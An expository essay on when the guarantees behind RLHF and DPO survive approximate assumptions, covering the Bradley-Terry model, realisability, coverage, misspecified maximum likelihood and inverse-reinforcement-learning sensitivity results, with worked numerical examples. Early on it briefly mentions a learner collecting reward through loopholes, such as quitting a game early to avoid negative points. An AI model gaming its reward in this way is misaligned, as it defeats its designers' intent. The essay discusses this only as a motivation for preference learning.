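# Theoretical guarantees in preference learning when their assumptions hold only approximately

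## How language models learn from preferences, and what the theorems assume

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that moves a model towards the responses people prefer. A model's policy is its probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a training method then shifts the policy towards their choices. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a numerical score to the choices and then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the choices in one step.

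Both methods come with guarantees, which are theorems that bound how far a learned score or policy lies from a stated target if certain assumptions about people, data and models hold. No real training run meets those assumptions exactly, so in practice it matters how much of a guarantee still holds when they are met only approximately. Working that out requires knowing where each assumption is used in the proof, and the mathematics is short enough to follow in full.

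### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning traditionally starts from a reward function that a designer writes by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this goes wrong because success is hard to define in many tasks, and because a learner may collect reward through loopholes, such as by leaving a game early to avoid negative points. Learning from human comparisons instead is easier for both the designer and the people judging. Two research groups independently introduced this idea in 2011, calling it preference-based reinforcement learning, and the term RLHF came later.

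A comparison dataset is a list of triples, each with a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, used a public set of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic; each dialogue ends with two machine-written responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. The label carries no information about how much better the winner was. Something has to connect these yes-or-no choices to a numerical reward, and in most of the theory that something is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a reward r(x, y) for every response such that

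P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal its reward minus the other's.

Suppose response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 independent judgments should favour A. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same figure. Only differences within a prompt matter, so even unlimited comparisons can determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

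The formula contains the first assumption, that a single score explains the preferences. This constrains the probabilities of people's choices as well as their ranking of the responses. If a third response C has reward 0, B beats C with probability 0.73, and the model requires A to beat C with log-odds of 1 + 1 = 2, a probability of 0.88. People who choose A over C with probability 0.73 or 0.99 violate the model even though they rank the three responses consistently, and for some sets of preferences no score exists. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, list two common causes: different qualities decide different comparisons, which can produce cycles, and different annotators want different things. Whether a score exists can also depend on how a developer builds the dataset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does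 Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley-Terry score always exists if the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt. They treat it as a warning sign that a score may not exist if someone produced the winning responses by editing the losing ones.

Disagreement among annotators does not violate the Bradley-Terry model. Two people who judge A against B independently, each with a 0.73 chance of choosing A, agree only 61% of the time. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study of summaries, pairs of judges agreed 65% of the time in one comparison and 87% in another. If every pair of summaries had the same reward gap, the model would produce these rates with gaps of about 1.2 and 2.6, so agreement rates alone can't refute it.

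The next step fits the reward. A network r_φ with adjustable parameters φ assigns a score to each response, and training looks for the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

Each label pushes the winner's fitted score up relative to the loser's, with a weight equal to the probability that the current fit gives to the opposite label. When the fitted gap between A and B is 1, the 73 labels for A each push the gap up with weight 0.27, and the 27 labels for B each push it down with weight 0.73. The two totals cancel, so the fitted gap stays at 1, which is the true gap.

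That balance depends on the labels being independent draws from the assumed model, because maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the separate labels. Real labels are often collected in related groups. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Its annotators ranked K responses at a time, and the training procedure split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six labels. These labels are dependent, because ranking A above B and B above C implies ranking A above C. Zhu and colleagues show that the fit still converges to the true reward if the rankings follow the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model, but with a larger variance than a method that treats each ranking as one observation. This failure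 of independence is fairly benign, whereas labels that depart systematically from the model would change the reward the fit converges to.

Maximum likelihood also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, but with finite data there may be no minimum. If a pair has a single label and the network can fit that pair independently of the others, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the fitted gap grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore stops short of a minimum, whereas the theorems describe the model at the minimum.

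### From a reward to a policy

RLHF now trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the prompts come from a dataset and the responses y come from π itself. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log(π/π_ref); it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the fitted reward is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the output.

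The theorems also assume coverage, which means that the comparisons represent the responses that matter. The expectation is over responses that the policy produces during training, but the comparisons contain responses that some model produced earlier. A reward that fits the comparisons perfectly may therefore be wrong about responses unlike any of them. Theorists measure coverage with constants that differ from one result to the next. In practice, coverage is hard to achieve because developers like to reuse public datasets. Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment used comparisons between samples from a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they had no access to the model that produced the responses, so they trained a substitute reference policy on the winning responses.

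### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Take one prompt x. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign gives a quantity to minimise, the average over responses from π of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new policy,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to minimise into KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The constant Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore π*, the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

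The argument is complete only if training can select π*. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula for a "general non-parametric policy class", which means the policy may be any probability distribution. This is the assumption of realisability, that the true reward or the optimal policy is among the models under consideration. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so the closed form can fail.

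With π* in hand, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The formula expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. As it stands it is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z(x) is the same for both responses. It cancels:

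P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β · log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β · log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

The last step puts a trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown π* and applies maximum likelihood as before. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

This is the reward-fitting loss with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's.

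The responses A and B show the bookkeeping. Let them be the only two responses, let the reference policy give each a probability of 0.5, and set β to 1. Then Z is 0.5 · (e² + e¹), about 5.05, and its logarithm is 1.62. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27. The implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. Each is 1.62 below the true reward, and their difference is still 1. (That the policy's probabilities match the preference probabilities is a coincidence of β = 1 and an even reference. With β = 0.5 the optimal policy would give A 0.88.)

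Existing results also describe, in outline, what DPO finds when realisability fails. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO recovers the RLHF policy if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward as its implicit reward. If none does, DPO finds the closest available fit to the preference probabilities, where closeness depends on how often the dataset compares each pair. Two developers who use the same annotators but sample pairs differently would then get different policies. Pukdee and colleagues obtain a matching result for explicit reward models, though even a perfect fit determines the preferences only for pairs that the dataset compares.

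The single-score assumption and realisability are easy to confuse because both concern whether the right answer is available. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. A larger network can reduce the error from limited capacity, but not the error that arises when no score fits the preferences. The exact theorems assume both conditions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model holds and the true reward lies in the fitted class, one function in the class achieves the lowest possible logistic loss on every pair at once. Without those conditions, the fit may have to accept a higher loss on some pairs to lower it on others, and an extra term stays in the bound.

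RLHF penalises the policy for its distance from the reference policy at every training step. In DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, the KL penalty has its intended effect only at the optimal solution, so if training stops before reaching the optimum, there is no guarantee of how close the policy is to the reference.

### What a guarantee can be about

Theorems in this field bound different quantities, and the word "converges" can refer to any of them.

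Some theorems bound the error in the reward itself. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features. They show that, with n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate is within a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n) of the true reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the error. The distance in this bound weights each direction of error by how much the compared responses differ in that direction. If no compared pair differs in some feature, an error in that feature's coefficient does not add to the distance.

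A developer usually cares more about regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy gets than the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that a good estimate of the reward doesn't guarantee low regret. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it learns from. The dataset covers the best response adequately but has little data on some of the alternatives, so their estimated rewards can be far too high, which leads the policy to pick them. A variant that lowers each response's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty has regret that shrinks like 1/√n on the same problem, where n is the number of comparisons. The example is artificial and omits the KL penalty used in RLHF, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a rough form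 of the same adjustment. Still, it shows that no general theorem can derive low regret from reward recovery without a further condition on coverage or on the method.

Low regret also does not imply that the learner has recovered the reward. If A's reward is higher than B's, a policy that always answers A is optimal in the unpenalised problem, whether B's reward is 1 or −100.

Other results concern excess risk, the loss of the fitted model minus the lowest loss any predictor could reach. For A against B, the lowest reachable average loss is 0.58 because the labels are noisy. A model that rates the two equally has a loss of 0.69, so its excess risk is 0.11. Excess risk is an average over the pairs in the data distribution, so, like the reward bound, it can be tiny even when the model is badly wrong about responses that rarely appear in the comparisons.

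The most familiar quantity is accuracy on pairs, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the response that the annotator preferred. Wills and colleagues connect it to excess risk by a standard inequality:

best possible accuracy − accuracy of the model ≤ √(2 · excess risk).

Because of the square root, a tight accuracy guarantee requires a very small excess risk. An excess risk of 0.02 guarantees accuracy only to within 20 percentage points of the best possible, and a guarantee of 2 points requires an excess risk of 0.0002. The inequality also doesn't limit excess risk when accuracy is high. A model that puts the reward gap between A and B at 10 instead of 1 orders the pair correctly and has the best possible accuracy, 0.73, but its excess risk is about 2.1. A policy optimised against that reward with β = 1 would answer A almost every time, whereas the optimal policy would do so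 73% of the time. The first policy's value under the KL-regularised objective would be 0.31 below the best possible value of 1.62.

Accuracy on pairs has a further weakness for DPO. A pair counts as correct if the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is higher after training than under the reference policy. If the reference gives the winner a probability of 0.01 and the loser 0.10, and training changes these to 0.008 and 0.02, the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the pair counts as correct. Yet the loser is still more probable than the winner, both have become less probable, and the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared. Wills and colleagues therefore state that this accuracy does not establish that the model's responses have improved.

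They also give the simplest example of a bound that can be adjusted when an assumption fails. If training stops at a loss ε above the minimum on the data, their bound on excess risk grows by exactly ε, and the accuracy bound gains the same ε under its square root. Their bound still requires independent samples, and most of the other assumptions have no correction this simple.

| Assumption | What it licenses | An everyday failure |
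|---|---|---|
| A single score explains the preferences | Writing every preference probability as the sigmoid of a reward difference | Annotators with different priorities label the same kind of prompt |
| The policy class contains the optimal policy (realisability) | Using the closed-form solution, and treating the DPO minimiser as the RLHF policy | The network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses |
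| The data cover the relevant responses (coverage) | Trusting the fitted reward on responses that the trained policy produces | A developer reuses comparisons between another model's responses |
| Labels are independent draws from the assumed model | Multiplying label probabilities into one likelihood, and counting each label as new evidence | A developer splits one annotator's ranking into many pairs |
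| Training fully minimises the loss | Applying a theorem about the minimiser to the model that training produced | Training ends after a fixed number of passes over the data |

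## When an approximately true assumption still supports a guarantee

Researchers who apply these theorems know that the assumptions fail in everyday ways. The usual defence has four steps:

1. The theorem holds under assumption A.
2. Real people, data and models satisfy A up to a small violation.
3. The conclusion changes little when A is slightly false.
4. So the conclusion nearly holds in practice.

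Step 3, the stability premise, is a separate mathematical claim that does not follow from the original theorem. A theorem of the form "if A holds, the trained policy is optimal" implies nothing about cases where A is even slightly false. A further argument has to show that the policy moves away from optimal only gradually as the error in A grows, and how fast.

If the fitted reward equals the true reward, a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward picks the best response and has zero regret. If every fitted score can be wrong by up to 0.1, the regret is at most 0.2, because at worst the best response scores 0.1 too low and the chosen one 0.1 too high. The regret guarantee is therefore stable under small errors, but the guarantee that the policy picks the best response is not. If two responses have true rewards of 2.00 and 1.99, errors of just over 0.005 can make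 the policy pick the worse one every time, and any smaller error can do the same when the true rewards are close enough.

### Violation size and amplification factor

A violation size is a number that says how far an assumption is from holding, in a stated measure. An amplification factor is the number by which a bound multiplies the violation size to give the loss in the guarantee. A result that supplies the stability premise then has the general form

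loss in guarantee ≤ statistical error + amplification factor × violation size.

In the regret example, the violation size is the largest error in any score, 0.1, and the amplification factor is 2. The factor is 1 in Wills and colleagues' bound on excess risk when training stops short of the minimum. Some bounds contain the square root of the violation instead, which is worse for small violations because the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01.

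A small violation guarantees a useful regret bound only if the factor multiplying it is small enough, so that factor has to be computed. Suppose the rewards of all responses lie within 3 of each other. A violation of 0.1 with a factor of 2 gives a useful bound of 0.2. With a factor of 100 the bound is 10, which is larger than any possible regret. That bound is still true, but it doesn't show that the regret is large. Showing that requires an example in which the large loss occurs.

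The size of a violation can be measured in several ways, including KL divergence and the share of wrong labels. Triangle-curl, which sums preference log-odds around three responses, measures how far preferences are from being explained by a single score for each response. The notes *Misspecification in Statistical Models* describe an index by Lindsay and Liu that is roughly the number of samples a test needs to detect that the model is false.

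It also matters whether a violation size is a maximum or an average. Suppose the errors in the fitted scores average 0.1 over the responses in the training comparisons, instead of being at most 0.1 everywhere. A response that makes up one in a thousand of the compared responses can then have a score that is 50 too high, because this adds only 0.05 to the average. The policy will pick that response whatever its true reward. No finite multiple of the average error bounds the regret unless something limits how rare the policy's responses may be in the data. Coverage is such a limit, and it enters a bound as an amplification factor. A guarantee that needs only a small average violation is therefore stronger than one that needs a small worst-case violation. A negative result, however, is more serious if the failure occurs even when the worst-case violation is small.

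### What a misspecified fit converges to

The statistical error in the general form comes from having finitely many labels and shrinks as the number of labels grows. The violation term comes from misspecification, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out what a maximum-likelihood fit estimates when the model is misspecified.

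The derivation is short, and Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a lecture for an introductory statistics course, sets it out. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f_θ the model with parameter θ. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

E_g[log f_θ(X)] = E_g[log g(X)] − KL(g ‖ f_θ).

The first term on the right does not depend on θ, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the truth to the model. If the model contains the truth, the smallest divergence is zero and the fit converges to the truth. Otherwise, given some regularity conditions and a unique minimum, it converges to the member of the model with the smallest divergence.

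The model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence can still be wrong about the quantity of interest. White writes that the estimate "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". The lecture's example is an exponential distribution, whose fitted rate is one divided by the average of the data. Suppose the data are waiting times spread evenly between 0 and 2 minutes. The fitted rate converges to 1 per minute, which gives the correct average wait but also gives a probability of 13.5% to waits of more than 2 minutes, which never happen. More data makes the estimate of that probability more precise but doesn't correct it. The usual standard error for the rate is also wrong. It is 1/√n for n observations, whereas the sandwich estimator, which allows for misspecification, gives 0.58/√n.

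The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model except that they click at random on 2% of comparisons. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the share of labels favoring A falls from 0.731 to 0.726, and the fitted gap converges to 0.98. If A's reward exceeds B's by 6.9, the share falls from 0.999 to 0.989, and the fitted gap converges to 4.5. In both cases the fitted model reproduces the label probabilities for that pair exactly, so its KL divergence from the labels is zero, and the error in the reward can't be detected from labels on that pair, however many are collected.

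With 1,000 labels on the pair, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.07 when the true gap is 1 and 0.30 when it is 6.9. With 100,000 labels, the standard errors are ten times smaller, but the errors from the random clicks stay at 0.02 and 2.4. Sampling error is larger than the error from random clicks until about 9,000 labels for the small gap, while random clicks cause the larger error almost from the start for the large gap.

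### Small errors in a model of human behaviour

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of people yields a nearly correct reward. They study inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner watches a person act and infers the reward that would explain the actions. When the reward has parameters θ, the person takes action a in situation s with probability h(a | s; θ), which the learner models as m(a | s; θ). The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. The learner fits θ by maximum likelihood under m, although the data come from h.

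Hong and colleagues measure the size of the violation in two ways. The worst-case measure is the largest KL divergence from h to m over all situations and all possible rewards. The average measure is the KL divergence from h to m at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the learner's model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any learner's model, any dataset and any ε above zero, there is a person whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, but for whom the squared error of the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The theorem also requires every action in the dataset to be the person's most likely action in that situation, so the error can't be blamed on an unlucky sample.

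Their example has a single situation. The actions are numbers a between 0 and 1, the reward is a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ), and the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality. A high θ favours actions near 1 and a low θ favours actions near 0. The person behaves as the learner assumes, except that when θ is below 0.001, the person's probability density in a tiny window around one action is a billion times higher. If θ is below 0.001, the window is at a = 1, and the dataset consists of that one action, the learner infers that θ is close to 1, which is nearly the largest possible error. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the person chooses an action inside it only about 3 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.006.

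Theorem 3 is the good news. It assumes that h and m are strongly log-concave in θ, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere as θ changes, at a rate of at least c. Then the inferred reward θ̂ and the true reward θ* satisfy

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(h ‖ m)],

where the divergence is the average one. The amplification factor is 2/c. The left side is a squared distance, so a divergence four times smaller only halves the bound on the distance itself. The bound has no statistical error because Hong and colleagues assume it away: a learner with the correct model of the person would recover θ* exactly from the dataset.

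The published proof has a gap in its last step, which treats choices the person made under the true reward as if the person had made them under the inferred reward. With unlimited data, a shorter argument proves the same bound. Let L(θ) be the average of −log m(a | s; θ) over the person's choices.

- The fit θ̂ minimises L, and L curves upwards at a rate of at least c, so L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is at least (c/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖².
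- No model predicts the choices better than their true probabilities do, so L(θ̂) is at least the average of −log h(a | s; θ*).
- Hence L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is at most the average KL divergence from h to m at θ*, and the bound follows.

This version requires strong log-concavity only of the learner's model. This is an advantage because nobody can check the curvature of a person's behaviour, but developers choose the model and can verify that it meets the requirement.

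The two theorems are consistent because Theorem 2 constructs a person for a given dataset, while Theorem 3 averages over the datasets that the person would produce. In the example, 9,997 of every 10,000 choices fall outside the window, and the learner's model describes them almost perfectly. The window also has to shrink in proportion to ε/n as the number n of observed actions grows. A spike that appears only at certain rewards also violates the log-concavity that the published Theorem 3 requires of the person. Hong and colleagues conclude that the failure is possible but unlikely in practice, which seems right for this construction.

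But log-concavity can fail for ordinary reasons. It roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the KL divergence for two familiar biases. One is a false belief about how actions affect the world, and the other is myopia, which they represent by a lower discount factor (the weight an agent gives to reward one step later). For false beliefs the divergence is at most

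(2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)²) · Δ,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ the discount factor and Δ the largest total error in the believed probabilities of what happens next. Their own grid experiment has five actions, a largest true reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the factor is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the beliefs gives a bound of 750 on the divergence, which is useless. The bound is linear in the violation, as the stability premise requires, and still supports no practical conclusion in the setting where Hong and colleagues test it.

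### What the experiments found

The experiments are more encouraging than these factors. The first set uses three grids of eight by four squares. A simulated person tries to reach a goal with a reward of 3, past lava and a waypoint with a reward of 1, and 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The learner is given everything except the goal's reward, for which it has 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues made the person either underestimate the chance of unintended moves or discount the future too heavily, and calculated the resulting behaviour exactly, so there was no sampling error. As the bias grew, the divergence and the reward error grew together, with the error rising less than proportionally. In one grid, both rose much faster with the size of the false belief than in the other grids, so the divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the false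 belief did.

The second set uses Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter is the pad's horizontal position, and the learner considers 32 possible values. The results average over ten datasets of 10,000 observations each. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways or had not finished learning the game. Small divergences again coincided with small reward errors.

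For the last experiment, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then changed the learner's model in steps from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The divergence and the reward error both fell as they did so, and no small model error produced a very bad reward. They found the same pattern when they kept the learner's model fixed and changed the player instead.

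These results support the claim that ordinary biases do not behave like the spike in Theorem 2. They provide much less evidence about language models, because every experiment infers a single number and the learner gets human data only through an imitation of ten people. Hong and colleagues do not report c for any environment, so the experiments test whether error rises smoothly with divergence, but not how close it comes to the bound.

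### From demonstrations to comparisons

Hong and colleagues study demonstrations, whereas RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons. The argument for Theorem 3 doesn't depend on people acting in sequence, so it also applies to an annotator who chooses between two responses. For one pair whose reward gap lies between −B and B, the Bradley-Terry model is strongly log-concave with c = σ(B) · σ(−B).

When gaps are at most 1, the amplification factor is about 10. For the annotators who click at random on 2% of comparisons, the KL divergence from the Bradley-Terry model at a true gap of 1 is 0.000054. The bound allows an error of 0.0235 in the gap, and the actual error is 0.0234. When gaps can be as large as 7, the factor is about 2,200. At a true gap of 6.9, the same annotators give a divergence of 0.016, the bound allows an error of 6.0, and the actual error is 2.4. The same rate of random clicking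 causes a much larger error when people almost always agree, because the labels then carry little information about the size of the gap.

With more than one parameter, c also depends on which pairs the dataset compares. If both items in every pair have the same value for some feature, the loss is flat in that direction and the factor is infinite. For a neural network, the loss is not convex in the weights, so the bound does not cover them. It can at best apply to the rewards the network assigns.

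Theorem 2 does not carry over directly, because its construction hides a spike among infinitely many possible actions, which can't be done when the choice is between two given responses.

### Results that depend on how one measures the error

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the model of behaviour still let a learner infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, and which let it infer a reward that ranks all policies in the same order. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the optimal policies right if the person takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability, however far the behaviour otherwise is from the assumed probabilities. Random clicks on 2% of comparisons don't change the inferred optimal policies, because they shrink the gap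 between two responses without reversing it. The learner gets the full ranking of policies right only if the sole error is in the temperature, the parameter that sets how noisy the choices are. A learner that assumes people act optimally has no protection against any misspecification.

That analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not. A second paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far apart two rewards are. It uses the STARC distance, which first removes any differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, including differences of scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated.

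With this measure, the results are much worse than those of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour depends continuously on the reward, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1. This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent between two responses. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational person picks A 50.25% of the time. If B's exceeds A's by 0.01, they pick A 49.75% of the time. The behaviours differ by only half a percentage point, but the rewards rank the responses in opposite orders.

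The effect of such a reversal depends on how the developer uses the reward. The gaps 0.01 and −0.01 are close in the ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues use. A policy trained with a KL penalty at β = 1 would barely move in either case. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring response would be wrong every time, but it would lose only 0.01 of reward per response, which is all there was to gain. Skalse and Abate object that ordinary distance can be tiny between rewards with opposite rankings and huge between rewards with the same ranking. Their objection holds when the scale of the reward has no meaning, but in RLHF a fixed β gives it one.

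A second disagreement concerns the discount factor. Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount factor by a multiple of its error, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error, however small, rules out a guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The reason is potential shaping, a transformation that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ. This addition doesn't change the behavior of an agent with discount factor γ. If the learner assumes 0.98 and the true factor is 0.97, the shaping terms for the two factors differ by 0.01 · Φ(s′). Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this difference can outweigh the true reward. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that only one reward fits the data and that the likelihood is strongly curved around it, which excludes the rewards that cause the problem.

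Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough for failure. If the true reward lies in some restricted set with probability 1 − δ, the learner searches only that set, and the guarantee is robust there, then the inferred reward is close to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For a language model, someone would have to specify that set and give evidence that people's rewards lie in it. The results on discounting matter less for most preference learning, because the standard methods score a whole response at once, without a discount factor. The problem of near-indifference still applies fully to comparisons.

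### Errors about the options a person considered

The kind of violation can also matter more than its size. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a learner that is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only packet the shopper noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

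Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. They classified the errors by whether the person had the best option available and by how the learner's assumed options differed from the real ones, and generated 24 cases for each class. Regret here is the reward lost relative to a learner that knows the person's real options, so it is negative when the error helped.

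| Did the person have the best option? | Error in the learner's assumed options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class. The values 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the real and the assumed options turns one case into the other without changing the person's choice. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average when both directions are equally likely.

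The mean in the last row is large because the learner can infer the opposite of what the person wants. This happens when the person lacks the best option and the learner also overlooks some of the person's poor ones, so that the person's choice is the worst option the learner has in mind. The largest regret in this class was 24.7, which alone accounts for half of the mean. The number of wrongly assumed options would therefore be a poor measure of the violation's size, because the same number can go with a small benefit or a complete reversal. A more natural bias also caused a regret of 0.666, when the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and the learner did not know this.

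Preference datasets avoid the most obvious form of this error because annotators see both options on the screen. But an annotator may read only the opening of each long response, and the learner will then attribute the choice to text the annotator never read.

### What an exact theorem can do without the stability premise

One reply is that exact theorems are useful even when their assumptions are false, because they explain why methods work and help people design new ones. The reply is largely right about design. Rafailov and colleagues found the DPO loss by solving an idealised problem exactly, but anyone can train a model with that loss and test the result without relying on the derivation.

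An exact theorem can also show that an assumption failed. If DPO and RLHF provably produce the same policy under certain assumptions but produce different policies in an experiment, at least one of those assumptions failed, and the proof lists the ones to check. Counterexamples, such as Zhu and colleagues' problem with four responses, don't need a stability premise either, because a single case is enough to refute a general claim.

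Explanations are harder to support with an approximately true assumption. Suppose someone says that DPO works on real data because its minimiser is the RLHF policy. The theorem behind this claim requires realisability, which real networks may not satisfy. The explanation can still be correct, but only if the mechanism in the proof still operates when realisability is violated, so it also depends on the stability premise.

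An exact theorem also doesn't show how much worse the result gets as the violation of its assumptions grows, or which of two methods will degrade more when the assumptions of both are false. Even if two methods provably agree under ideal conditions, either one could be far better in practice. Testing the trained models directly can show which is better on the tested prompts. For other prompts, the theorem adds support only if someone has bounded the effect of the violation there.

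## Preferences that no single score can represent

The theorems behind RLHF and DPO assume that one score per response explains people's choices. This assumption can fail with three or more responses, but not with two, because some score gap reproduces any probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a single pair.

### Why the log-odds around three responses must cancel

Write f(y₁, y₂) for the log-odds that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, f(y₁, y₂) equals s(y₁) − s(y₂) for some score s. Going around any three responses, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

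f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, a score exists, so longer loops don't need to be checked. For any fixed response y₀, we can define s(y) = f(y, y₀). The condition for y₁, y₂ and y₀ then gives f(y₁, y₂) = s(y₁) − s(y₂).

A cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, violates the condition because all three log-odds are positive and so cannot sum to zero. Some preferences with a clear ranking also violate it. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.73, the log-odds are each about 1, and the sum around the triangle is about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

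Careless annotators produce the same kind of violation. Suppose that A's true reward exceeds B's by 3.45, that B's exceeds C's by 3.45, and that annotators click at random on 2% of comparisons. The labels then have log-odds of 3.17 for A over B, 3.17 for B over C, and 4.50 for A over C. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 1.85. Any single score would make this difference zero, so no score can reproduce all three label probabilities.

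### Triangle-curl and the loss it causes

Triangle-curl turns the condition into a violation size. Wills and colleagues draw three responses to the same prompt independently from one distribution, add the log-odds around the triangle, and average the square of the sum:

triangle-curl = E[(f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁))²].

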